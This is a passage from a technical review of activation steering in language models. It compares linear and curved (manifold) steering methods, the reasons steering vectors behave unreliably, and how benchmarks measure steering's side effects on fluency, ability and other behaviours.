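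Neither kind of rotation would necessarily fix the straight path between two weekdays. Rotation preserves an activation's distance from the origin, but the weekday path goes wrong because it approaches the centre of the weekday circle. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and its centre is 5 units from the origin, in a direction perpendicular to the circle. Stretching the midpoint between Monday and Thursday to the same length as the day activations only moves it from 0.22 to 0.23 units away from the circle's centre.

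### Projecting the vector onto a flat subspace

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, often keep checking a solution they have already found. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, look for a steering vector that reduces this. They found that a single direction captures the tendency to overthink, but they argue that the estimated direction also contains interference from other dimensions. They therefore project it onto a low-dimensional subspace in which the model's activations lie. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, the projected vector is

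v′ = UUᵀv

The method then intervenes along v′ instead of v. Despite the method's name, the "manifold" is a flat subspace. Because v′ is still one fixed direction for every prompt, this is linear steering with a cleaner vector, in the terms used for the weekday experiments.

The projection removes only the interference that lies outside the subspace. If the interference is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, projecting onto 64 of them reduces its length by seven-eighths. But random error in a difference of averages is largest in the directions where the activations vary most. A subspace that contains 99% of the activations' variance would also contain roughly 99% of the error's variance, so the projection would remove very little of that error. The method should help most when the vector has a consistent unwanted component outside the subspace.

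In models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Huang et al. reduced the number of output tokens by up to 71% while maintaining or improving accuracy on several mathematical benchmarks. The same approach shortened outputs in code generation and factual question answering. Accuracy is a sensible measure of side effects here because the main danger is that the model stops checking its work when it needs to.

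Projection also doesn't determine how far to push. An activation can stay inside a flat subspace and still end up far beyond any natural activation. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) warns that a fixed push away from overthinking can overshoot and make the model reason too little. *Steering Large Reasoning Models Towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* addresses this by learning a transformation from the activations of verbose reasoning to those of concise reasoning, so the push depends on the starting point.

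Projecting onto the plane of the weekday circle would not change the straight path from Monday to Thursday, because that path already lies in the plane. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* faces the same difficulty. It represents a concept with many values as a flat region of several dimensions and steers by sampling points from it, which gives more varied behaviour than steering along a single direction. But a flat region that contains a circle also contains the circle's interior, so the sampling rule has to avoid the middle if outputs go wrong there.

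### Repairing the activation afterwards

Another approach is to add the steering vector as usual and then correct the result. Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on one billion activations from the residual stream. By learning to remove noise from corrupted activations, these models learn which activations are likely. The training needs no concept labels, and one model can work with any steering vector at the layer it was trained on.

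The usual way to repair something with a diffusion model is to add a moderate amount of noise and let the model remove it. A simple case shows what this does to a steered activation. Suppose that natural activations follow a bell curve with standard deviation s in some direction, and that the added noise has standard deviation σ. The best estimate of the clean activation then keeps this fraction of any shift away from the average:

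s² / (s² + σ²)

With σ = 0.5, a shift along a direction with s = 1 keeps 80% of its size, while a shift along a direction with s = 0.1 keeps only 4%. In this case the repair is a gradual version of Huang and colleagues' projection, shrinking the shift most where natural activations vary least. When activations lie on a curve or in clusters, a diffusion model can make corrections that a flat projection can't, such as moving a point outwards from the middle of the weekday circle. But if the days form separate clusters, the repaired activation would probably land on one day rather than between two.

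Luo and colleagues report that the repair makes steered text more fluent, and that the improvement grows as the diffusion model gets better at its own training task. The second finding is the stronger evidence because it suggests that the improvement comes from what the diffusion model has learned about natural activations. A repair could also restore fluency by adding enough noise to erase the steering completely, so a fair comparison has to match the strength of the intended effect before and after the repair.

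### Staying close to the local surface

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) hypothesize that among interventions that change the target concept equally, those that stay on the manifold of natural activations disturb other concepts less. They test this on concept erasure, which removes information about an attribute, such as gender, so that a classifier can no longer recover it.

They make no attempt to fit the whole manifold. Near any one point, a smooth surface looks flat, so they estimate only the flat patch around each activation. The method repeats these steps:

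1. Find the activation's nearest neighbours among unedited activations, and use the r directions in which they vary most as the local patch.
2. Train a nonlinear classifier to detect the concept, and find the direction that changes its prediction fastest.
3. Project that direction onto the local patch, giving more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more, and rescale the result to a unit vector d.
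4. Replace x with x − λ(x·d)d, choosing λ so that the step is no longer than a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.

Each step is straight, but the method recalculates the patch at each new position, so the whole path can bend. The neighbours always come from the original activations, so earlier edits can't change what counts as natural. Avitan and colleagues retrain the classifier every eight rounds because removing the easiest clue to a concept often leaves others.

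The step limit applies to each round, not to the total, so many rounds could still move an activation far. The published rule also rescales the projected direction to full length, so if almost all of the classifier's direction points out of the local patch, the method can still take a full step along the small remaining part, which has little effect on the concept. Unlike a rotation, each step also shortens the activation when λ is between 0 and 2, because it removes part of the activation along d. This shortening probably matters less than the change of direction, given the evidence that length carries little information about concepts.

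The team tested the approach in 119 settings. Of these, 39 paired 13 language models with three concepts in text, and 80 paired 40 attributes of face images with two limits on damage. The team trained new classifiers to measure how much of the target concept remained and how well other concepts survived. Adding MANCE to three earlier erasure methods consistently left less of the target concept and did little harm to the others. Two versions that begin with simpler linear erasure also balanced removing the target concept and preserving the others better than the same updates did without the restriction to the local patch.

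That last comparison is the most relevant to steering because it changes only the restriction. It supports the hypothesis without using a labelled order or a concept-specific curve, but it doesn't show that curvature matters. Projecting all activations onto one flat subspace would be a useful control, since it would separate the benefit of avoiding rare directions from the benefit of following a curved surface. The measurements also concern what classifiers can recover from activations, which is only indirectly related to what a model writes.

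### Recalculating the push

ODESteer updates the steering direction as the activation changes. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), it solves dx/dt = f(x) in small steps, where x is the activation and f(x) gives the steering direction, for a total time equal to the steering strength. If f were constant, this would be the same as adding a fixed steering vector. Because f varies with x, two activations can follow different curved paths, even though the method doesn't fit a curve through labelled values.

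*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces COBRAS, a method that combines a varying direction with rotation. It moves an activation along a sphere, towards nearby examples of the desired behaviour and away from examples of the undesired one, and restores the activation's original length. A separate gate weakens the steering or turns it off when the prompt doesn't resemble the examples.

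Steering can seriously damage a model's other abilities, and the gate addresses this problem. In the team's experiments, several earlier methods improved truthfulness but substantially reduced scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. COBRAS outperformed earlier methods in nearly all combinations of four models and three kinds of task, and largely preserved performance on unrelated prompts. The adaptive version of Angular Steering and the gate in Spherical Steering also reduced damage by leaving some activations unchanged. Part of the apparent advantage of curved geometry may therefore come from steering less often, and a gate could give an ordinary vector the same benefit.

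*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) departs further from the original method by training small additions to the model's attention weights. The additions are fixed after training, but their effect on activations depends on the surrounding text. On AxBench, which scores how well a model expresses a requested concept while following instructions fluently, MetaSteer scored 1.55 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.32 for prompting. The method makes no assumption about whether concepts are straight or curved. It also doesn't explicitly keep activations near natural ones, so its success isn't evidence that doing so helps.

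### What counts as a natural activation

All these methods depend on some idea of which activations are natural. The strictest definition includes only activations that some prompt produces without steering. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, steering almost surely produces activations outside this set.

We can see roughly why most points on a straight line are not natural activations by counting. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limit on prompt length, so it accepts finitely many prompts and can produce only finitely many activations. A line through activation space contains infinitely many points, but only finitely many of them can match an activation that a prompt produces.

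This objection also applies to a fitted spline, because a curve also contains infinitely many points. Even the centroids it passes through are averages, and there is no reason for any prompt to produce exactly the average of seven other prompts' activations. The objection applies to rotated, projected and repaired activations for the same reason. It doesn't apply to an activation copied from a real prompt when that activation is considered on its own. But it may apply once someone pastes the activation into another prompt, because no single prompt necessarily produces that activation together with the ones around it.

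The strict definition therefore can't show that curved steering is better than straight steering. It also doesn't measure how far a steered activation is from the nearest natural one, and a difference in the last decimal place might not affect the output. The result matters more for research that uses steering to draw conclusions about prompts. If a steered model behaves badly, there may be no prompt that would make it behave the same way.

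A looser definition counts an activation as natural if it is close to ones that prompts produce. This can favour a spline, but the result depends on how one measures closeness. Suppose the activations for one day vary independently by about 1 unit in each of 100 directions. Two of them are typically 14 units apart, while the centroid of all of them is only about 10 units from each. Measured by distance to the recorded activations, the centroid looks very natural, because it is closer to them than they typically are to each other. But almost all the recorded activations are about 10 units from the centre, so a measure that compares an activation's distance from the centre with this typical distance would count the centroid as unusual.

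Closeness to natural activations doesn't reliably indicate whether an intervention is harmless. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), an early paper on steering for truthfulness, reports that pushing LLaMA 7B's activations 20 standard deviations in random directions barely changed the model's behaviour, although such activations must be far from natural ones.

Aparin and Gaintseva also found the reverse. They turned the part of rotated activations unrelated to the steering vector by about 11°, keeping the length and concept score fixed. Turning it towards directions in which activations vary a lot raised perplexity by 32–43%, compared with 15–21% for random directions, though each figure averages only two runs. A method like MANCE favours these high-variation directions, which are also likely to be the ones the model uses most. A small step along them can replace one plausible meaning with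 another, which would be a side effect even if the new activation were natural.

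## Does curvature explain why linear steering fails?

Wurgaft and colleagues blame the incoherent text and off-target effects of linear steering on the assumption that activation space is flat. Curvature could explain these problems, but so could several explanations in which every concept is represented by a straight line. The case for curvature is fairly good for weekdays and for the number forecasts of Sarfati and colleagues. For traits such as sycophancy or refusal, the experiments so far don't distinguish curvature from the other explanations.

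In a rerun of the weekday test, steering along the spline and steering along the straight line scored almost equally, which weakens the case that curvature explains why linear steering fails. Changes in activation length, another proposed explanation, also seem to matter little.

### What curvature predicts

The idealised week shows how a fixed vector could fail on a curve. Suppose the vector moves Monday forward to Tuesday. Friday is on the opposite side of the circle, so the same vector moves it backwards, to somewhere near Thursday. The vector pushes three of the seven days the wrong way. Averaging all seven next-day vectors wouldn't help, because their average is exactly zero.

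If curvature explains why linear steering fails, how much a vector helps should depend on where along the curve the activation starts, and should change gradually as that starting point moves.

Short steps should also be much safer than long ones. On a circle of radius 1, a straight step of 0.1 along the tangent ends 0.005 away from the circle, while a step of 1 ends 0.41 away, so making the step ten times as long makes the error 83 times as large. Linear and manifold steering should therefore agree over short distances, and at any distance if the concept lies on a straight line.

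If curvature explains why linear steering fails, curved methods should also help most where curvature is greatest. Raval and colleagues report this pattern for Curveball, but their evidence is weak because stretched coordinates can raise their curvature ratio even on a flat surface.

### Questions that move the wrong way

Linear steering often pushes individual answers the wrong way. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied contrastive activation addition to 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour. They built each vector from 250 questions, added it at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, and tested it on 500 other questions. For each question, they measured the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour, minus its raw score for the other answer. Steering raised this difference on average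 but lowered it on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Steering worked better on datasets where the activation differences from individual question pairs pointed in similar directions. It also worked better where the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the steering vector. The team measured this separation as

d′ = (distance between the two averages) / (typical spread within each group)

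*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis made public in February 2026, examines these patterns in more detail. Individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. The steering vector is shorter because it is the average of the differences, and those that point in conflicting directions partly cancel. If the differences are all about equally long, a typical one points about 60° away from the steering vector in the best datasets and more than 75° away in the worst.

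Braun concludes that a single vector is too simple for behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. But the answer letters could produce the same ratios in a flat space, just as they could explain the two groups of pushes in Curveball. Braun recorded activations at the answer token, so each difference could be a behaviour vector plus or minus a perpendicular letter vector. The letter vector would cancel in the average. The ratio would then be 2 if the letter vector were 1.7 times as long as the behaviour vector, and 4 if it were 3.9 times as long.

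The effect of steering on answer letters could also explain why some answers move the wrong way. Suppose that steering adds b to the score of the matching answer and t to the score of A, whatever the question. The total effect is b + t when A is the matching answer and b − t when B is. If t is larger than b, half the questions in a balanced dataset move the wrong way, even though the average effect is still b. According to Braun, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) partly attributes the unreliability to preferences for particular answer tokens. Sorting the failures by letter would test this explanation, since curvature gives no reason to expect them to depend on the letter.

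Agreement between the differences may not cause steering to work. Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but performed about equally well. Adding an instruction or examples that encouraged the behaviour made the differences agree much more closely, but steering was no more reliable. The extra agreement may come from the added text, which was the same for every question in a dataset. Braun acknowledges that the evidence is correlational, and suggests that agreement and successful steering may both result from a coherent linear representation.

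Linear classifiers separated the two kinds of answer even in datasets where steering worked poorly, but this is weak evidence that the behaviours are linear. Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations that trained the classifiers, and in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of 1,000 points.

A better test of curvature would predict each question's difference vector from its starting activation, after removing the effect of the letters. If the predicted vectors steered new questions better than the average vector, the right direction would depend on position, as curvature requires. A gradual change in direction would suggest a curve, and a few abrupt changes would suggest separate clusters.

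### Overlapping concepts around a straight axis

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the variation between prompts without assuming that concepts are curved. Its cylinder is a set of coordinates around a straight line, not a surface on which activations lie. The paper assumes that each concept is a direction, but not that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap.

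For one prompt, let v be the vector from the current activation to one that expresses the target concept. It is a sum of contributions from many concepts:

v = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + α₃a₃ + …

Gao and colleagues call the line along v the axis. Each contribution has a part along the axis and a part across it, and the parts across it cancel out. But a steering vector averaged over many prompts usually points somewhat away from any one prompt's axis. Its off-axis part can help if it mostly adds the target concept, and hinder if it mostly adds other concepts. The team simplifies the off-axis directions to a plane and calls the helpful regions "sensitive sectors".

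Knowing v is not enough to tell which sectors are helpful. For example, suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) in a two-dimensional space. The vector (1, 1) could then be one unit of each of the first two concepts or 1.41 units of the third. Gao and colleagues prove that this ambiguity arises whenever there are more concepts than dimensions. They conclude that nobody can reliably predict the result for a single prompt from v and the steering vector alone.

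The hypothesis was tested on 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. One experiment gradually removed the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each prompt's axis. When more of that part was kept, both the target concept and incoherent text appeared at lower steering strengths. This fits the hypothesis, but removing part of a vector also shortens it. Removing all of the perpendicular part halves the length of a vector 60° from the axis, and a shorter vector would need a higher strength to produce either effect anyway. Restoring the vector's original length would show whether its direction matters.

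They also compared pairs of prompts and found that prompts with similar difference vectors did not tend to show the concept at similar strengths (correlation −0.034). The hypothesis predicts this, but noisy measurements would give the same result. On the weekday circle, in contrast, each day has a different vector to the next day, so prompts with similar vectors should respond similarly. If noise isn't the cause, the lack of correlation is slight evidence against a simple curve.

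The team also mapped how steering in different directions affects a single prompt. They optimised vectors of 20 different lengths to produce a target sentence and used the main direction in which the vectors varied as the axis. Pushing to one side of this axis made the sentence more likely and pushing to the other made it less likely. The side that made it more likely stayed about the same along the axis. But every optimisation started from a multiple of v, so the main direction was likely to be close to v anyway. Any smooth function also tends to rise on one side of a point and fall on the other. The maps are therefore compatible with the hypothesis, but they would look similar under most alternatives.

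The hypothesis and the curvature explanation differ on the straight path from a prompt's own activation to one that expresses the concept. Gao and colleagues consider this path ideal, but if curvature is the problem, steering should go wrong in the middle of it. For weekdays, the straight path ran between two centroids and the outputs still jumped between days, which favours curvature. Repeating the comparison with the 100 concepts, and checking the text at intermediate strengths, would show which explanation fits concepts more ordinary than weekdays.

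### Crowded directions

Overlap between directions can also make steering easier. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered with single features, which are entries in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. For each feature, they found the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts. They measured a feature's crowding by its average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary.

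Crowded features tended to need less strength. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B, it was −0.29 at layer 20 and −0.51 at layer 22, but too weak at layer 24 to distinguish from chance. In Qwen3 8B, crowding did not predict the required strength among the features that reached the threshold. Even where the correlation was strong, crowding predicted only how the features ranked by required strength, not how much each needed.

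Khan and colleagues give a linear explanation. Pushing an activation by α along one feature also moves it by αc along a neighbour, where c is the cosine similarity between the two. If the neighbours also promote refusal, the effects add up. In support, they found that neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with an overall refusal direction. However, they defined this direction as the average of their selected features, so a feature close to many of the others would tend to have well-aligned neighbours anyway.

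A feature that needs little steering strength may still give poor control, because neighbouring features may add side effects. The team left these side effects to future work.

Under this explanation, the required steering strength depends on the dictionary, which is the same for every prompt. If curvature is responsible, the strength should also depend on where each activation starts, so measuring it for each prompt could distinguish the two explanations.

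But crowding could be a sign of curvature. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by looking for groups of dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions. If other crowded groups also lie along curves, steering their features in a straight line should work over short distances but fail over long ones. Comparing long steps along a fitted curve with equally long straight steps would test this.

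### One vector, four tasks

Hewitt trained one vector that steers towards four tasks at four strengths, and two vectors whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. One of the tasks is to write replies with negative sentiment. The training made suitable replies more likely and penalized large changes to the model's output distribution.

A network can produce such effects with ordinary threshold units, which output zero until their input reaches a certain level. For example, the combination

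max(0, α − 1) − 2·max(0, α − 2) + max(0, α − 3)

is positive only when α is between 1 and 3, so it could trigger a behaviour at moderate strengths and not at higher ones. Similarly, max(0, x + y − 1) is zero if either x or y is 1 and the other is 0, but positive if both are 1. A large model has many thousands of nonlinear units, so an optimiser has plenty of combinations to exploit.

The experiments show that not every direction keeps its meaning at every steering strength, but they don't show that most directions lose it. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear. To find out how common the problem is, researchers could steer with difference-of-centroid vectors for many traits and check whether raising the strength ever produces an unrelated behaviour.

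Hewitt's vectors don't refute manifold steering either. A straight line with four unrelated behaviours along it probably leaves the natural activations, and supporters of manifold steering already expect unpredictable results outside them. But they would usually expect vague or incoherent outputs, while Hewitt's vectors steer successfully towards each task. If curvature were the explanation, behaviour should also change in an order that reflects the concept, rather than switch between unrelated tasks.

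Repeating the optimisation while keeping every steered activation close to natural ones would show whether the problem also occurs near the manifold. If one vector could still steer towards four tasks, staying near the manifold would not guarantee predictable control. If it couldn't, the effect would depend on leaving the manifold.

The results also weaken other evidence that relies on optimisation. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would produce chosen outputs, and the activations they found resembled the activation manifold. But Hewitt's experiments show that a search can also find activations that produce the right output for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works. The weekday search had less freedom because it used only 32 directions near the end of the model. Gao and colleagues optimised a vector for each prompt, so their maps are more vulnerable to this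 problem.

The results matter even though the vectors are artificial, because people have good reason to use them. Hewitt argues that optimised vectors steer better than differences of centroids while preserving quality.

Ordinary steering vectors may not represent concepts cleanly either. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. If the vectors represented their concepts, the matching features should have ranked high, but they appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no more often than chance. The autoencoders may partly explain this result, but successful steering is still weak evidence that a vector is the model's own representation of a concept.

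### When a straight step stays on the manifold

*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check whether a representation is locally straight. The tangent space at an activation contains the directions in which the activation can move slightly while staying on the manifold. If a concept is a ray from the origin, strengthening it moves the activation along the ray, so the tangent direction is the activation's own direction. On a circle around the origin, the two are perpendicular. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space therefore keeps the parts that lie along rays and removes the parts that lie on circles.

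One test of this used a small network trained both to add numbers modulo 53, which it did with circles, and to reconstruct a list of inputs, which it did with straight directions. When only the tangent part was kept, the network could still reconstruct the list, but its addition fell to chance. Keeping only the rest preserved addition and badly damaged the reconstruction.

In three larger models, they tested how well each part revealed what the model was computing. They used the J-lens, a tool that estimates from an activation which words the model is inclined to produce. In Qwen2.5 7B, the tangent part alone worked at least as well as the whole activation on all six sets of tests. In OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, it did at least as well on four of the six, including tests of typos and poetry. But on arithmetic, removing the tangent part improved the results in OLMo, and the whole activation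 did better than either part in Llama.

This suggests that straight directions carry much of the information about many concepts, while arithmetic relies more on curves. It would also explain why curved steering looks strongest on tasks such as adding days to a date. But the J-lens is a linear tool, so it may miss information that the model stores in other ways. Mackey and colleagues also didn't test steering. A direct test would measure the tangent part for many concepts first, then check whether it predicts where straight steering works as well as curved steering.

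The paper also proves that two models can give the same outputs on every normal prompt but respond differently when their activations are pushed slightly off the manifold. To demonstrate this, the team added a small trained component to Llama that made the J-lens show "toaster" instead of "banana" for one sentence but hardly changed the model's outputs.

Curvature can make linear steering fail only if the straight step leaves the manifold and the model responds badly to the resulting activation. The manifold's shape determines only whether the step leaves it. Leaving the manifold doesn't always cause a bad response, since large random pushes barely affected LLaMA 7B in the previous section's example.

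### Sudden changes on a straight path

Linear steering can also cause sudden jumps in behaviour when nothing is curved. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compared steering with putting examples of a behaviour in the prompt. They used yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism, with up to 128 examples. According to their theory, examples give the model evidence for a persona, while steering changes how likely the model considers the persona before it sees any evidence. The two effects add up in the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of the behaviour divided by the probability of its opposite:

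log-odds = b + aα + cN^(1−k)

Here α is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the model's answers. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

A steady change in log-odds produces an uneven change in probability. If the log-odds rise evenly from −6 to 6, the probability rises from 0.2% to 99.8%, but the rise from 10% to 90% happens in about the middle third of the path. The answers would therefore appear to switch suddenly, so a sudden switch is not by itself evidence of curvature. A plot of the log-odds would be more informative, because Bigelow and colleagues predict a straight line.

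Even a straight line in the log-odds wouldn't show that the natural activations are straight. In the made-up weekday read-out from the first section, the log-odds between Monday and Thursday also change steadily along the chord, although the days lie on a circle. A path between two days should pass through other days, but a yes-or-no question has no answers in between. If only the choice between two answers matters, a straight push may be enough, even if the activations are curved.

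The formula predicts the same shift for every question, so it can't be right if steering moves many of them the wrong way, as Braun and colleagues found in Llama 2. It also predicts that the probability levels off at high strengths, and it doesn't account for incoherent text. If the log-odds bend or fall as the strength increases, something other than a simple shift in belief must be involved. Comparing straight and curved paths that reach the same log-odds would show whether curvature is responsible.

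## How side effects are measured

Most experiments on curved steering measure the next token or the strength of one trait, and few test for other changes in behaviour. Each common measure of side effects misses some kinds of damage. A fair comparison also requires each method to change the target by the same amount, because weak steering usually does little harm.

### Measures on the next token

The simplest measure is leakage, the amount of probability that moves to tokens unrelated to the concept. Wurgaft and colleagues found that near the midpoint of straight paths between two answers, the unrelated tokens together sometimes had more probability than any single answer.

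A cruder version checks only whether the most likely token is one of the possible answers. Oozeer and colleagues used this check, which can give good results even when steering achieves little. In their alphabet task, a letter was the most likely token at 99% of the points on the learned paths, but the target letter had only 7% of the probability at the end of the paths.

Measures of distance from natural outputs, such as output energy, also detect unusual combinations of the possible answers. But they don't measure progress towards the target, so a method that barely steers gets an excellent score. Oozeer and colleagues say their method scored worse than older methods on letters and ages partly because the older methods "mostly fail to steer". A naturalness score means little unless researchers also report how far the output moved towards the target.

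A more specific measure is drift in a second coordinate, such as the spread of Sarfati and colleagues' number forecasts, but it only detects changes in properties that someone thought to measure.

These measures usually cover a single token, but small errors can add up over a reply. If each token had an independent 1% chance of being stray, 63% of 100-token replies would contain at least one stray token. Researchers have to generate whole replies to find out whether the model recovers from a stray token or continues in the wrong direction.

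### Fluency and perplexity

Researchers use perplexity in two ways. Some measure how well the steered model predicts ordinary text, and others measure how well the unsteered model predicts what the steered model wrote. The second method can give repetitive text a good score, because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

Perplexity can hide rare failures because it averages over all tokens. Suppose that steering has no effect on 99 tokens out of 100, but makes the correct token 100 times less likely on the remaining one. Perplexity then rises by only 4.7%, which is within the 5% limit that Abdullaev and colleagues used to choose their settings.

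Another language model can rate fluency directly. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score each reply's fluency as 0, 1 or 2, where 2 allows minor issues. This scale is too coarse to detect small declines. GPT-4o-mini also rated how strongly each reply expressed the target concept, so a bias in its judgement could affect both the measured benefit of steering and the measured loss of fluency.

Wurgaft and colleagues list a loss of variety in a model's replies among the known problems of linear steering. Perplexity and fluency ratings would not reveal this loss, because a model could answer a question fluently but in nearly the same words every time. Detecting it requires comparing several replies to the same prompt.

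### General ability and other behaviours

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) found that steering against an unwanted trait while the model writes can lower the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Applying the vector during fine-tuning instead, to reduce the training pressure toward the trait, preserved more of the model's ability.

However, a model can keep its abilities and still treat users differently. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released as SteeringControl, tested for such changes with 18 datasets. They steered three models to refuse fewer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias, then measured the effects on everything else. They used two formulas:

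effectiveness = average of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

Effectiveness is the average share of the possible improvement that steering achieved on the datasets for the target behaviour. Entanglement is the typical size of the unintended changes across all the other datasets.

Entanglement was below 2% on reasoning tests in every case. It was higher on social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and on moral and political judgements, exceeding 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and reaching about 5% in the other two models. Testing only reasoning ability would have missed most of these side effects.

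Some individual changes were much larger. Scores on social behaviours fell by up to 76%, and steering against refusal reduced scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political views by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

Siu and colleagues had already tried to limit side effects by rejecting any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Removing this filter made steering against refusal and hallucination more effective but often more than doubled entanglement. Changes in next-token predictions therefore partly predict wider side effects, although many side effects remained with the filter in place.

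For refusal and hallucination, a gate that applied steering only to relevant prompts reduced side effects, and steering was about as effective as without the gate, or more effective. The gate worked less well for bias because bias prompts were too similar to ordinary ones for it to tell them apart.

The entanglement score squares each change, so it treats improvements the same as losses. A 40-point change on one of 16 datasets also gives the same score, 10%, as a 10-point change on all 16.

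All five methods in the benchmark add vectors or remove a direction, so the results don't show whether curved steering would have fewer side effects. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that the side effects come from features that share the same space, but their data can't establish this.

### Prompting and fine-tuning as baselines

Asking for a behaviour in the prompt is often the simplest alternative to steering. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on 500 concepts. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and features from sparse autoencoders did poorly.

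The benchmark gives each reply three ratings from 0 to 2: C for expressing the concept, I for relevance to the instruction, and F for fluency. It then takes their harmonic mean:

overall score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score is zero if any rating is zero, so a method that does nothing gets no credit for leaving the text fluent. But the score combines benefits and side effects in a single number, so a reply that partly expresses the concept and is otherwise perfect gets the same 1.5 as one that fully expresses it in awkward prose.

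The examples used to build steering vectors may also contribute to side effects. The *AxBench* prompt for writing examples calls for responses related to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". A vector built from such examples could make the text less coherent as well as add the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute the result for sparse autoencoders. When they used a supervised procedure to choose and label the features, steering came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights. A poor score can therefore come from choosing the wrong direction rather than from a fault in steering along it.

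Yang and colleagues extended this kind of comparison to 23 methods and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, bias and resistance to harmful requests. In both sizes of Gemma 2 they tested, any activation steering method that made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting also had greater average side effects.

The table shows results for the smaller model on 50 concepts, relative to no steering. Ratings range from 0 to 2. The team chose the steering strength for each method that maximised its overall score. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

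| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Difference of centroids | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

A-PSR adds learned vectors at every layer and uses a gate to adjust their strength for each token. It made the model express the concept most strongly, but its replies were less relevant than with prompting. The ordinary steering vector was worse than prompting on every measure. Its effect on the concept was almost the same in the other languages as in English, but relevance and fluency fell by more than twice as much, so testing only in English would underestimate its side effects.

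Yang and colleagues exclude any method that raised the overall score by less than 0.1 from this comparison. This ruled out ten methods, including Spherical Steering, which rotates activations, and ODESteer, which recalculates the direction as it steers. Ordinary steering met the threshold. But the team steered at layer 20 to match the settings of three learned methods, and Spherical Steering and ODESteer might do better at another layer.

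The study's average side effect gives equal weight to eleven measures, each scaled to its range, so an average of 0.09 could mean a small loss on every measure or a total loss on one. Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores, and the improvement disappeared or reversed when the team steered in the opposite direction. This suggests that some side effects come from links between particular concepts, not just from general damage to the model.

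### Results that vary between models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tests how reliably three steering methods work across up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

Wurgaft et al. and Oozeer et al. both cite Da Silva et al. as evidence that linear steering causes problems, and treat such problems as a sign that a flat geometry is wrong. But Da Silva et al. tested three methods, none of which uses vectors made from differences of centroids. One of them, DoLa, contrasts the predictions of early and late layers and doesn't steer activations. The other two, function vectors and task vectors, carry a task from examples in one prompt to another prompt. Failures of these methods are weak evidence about whether a curved path would work better.

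The variation between models is a reason for caution about curved steering too, because these studies each tested three models or fewer. Raval and colleagues tested Curveball on two models, *PersonaManifold* used three, and Oozeer and colleagues used one.

### Steering one value and moving the others

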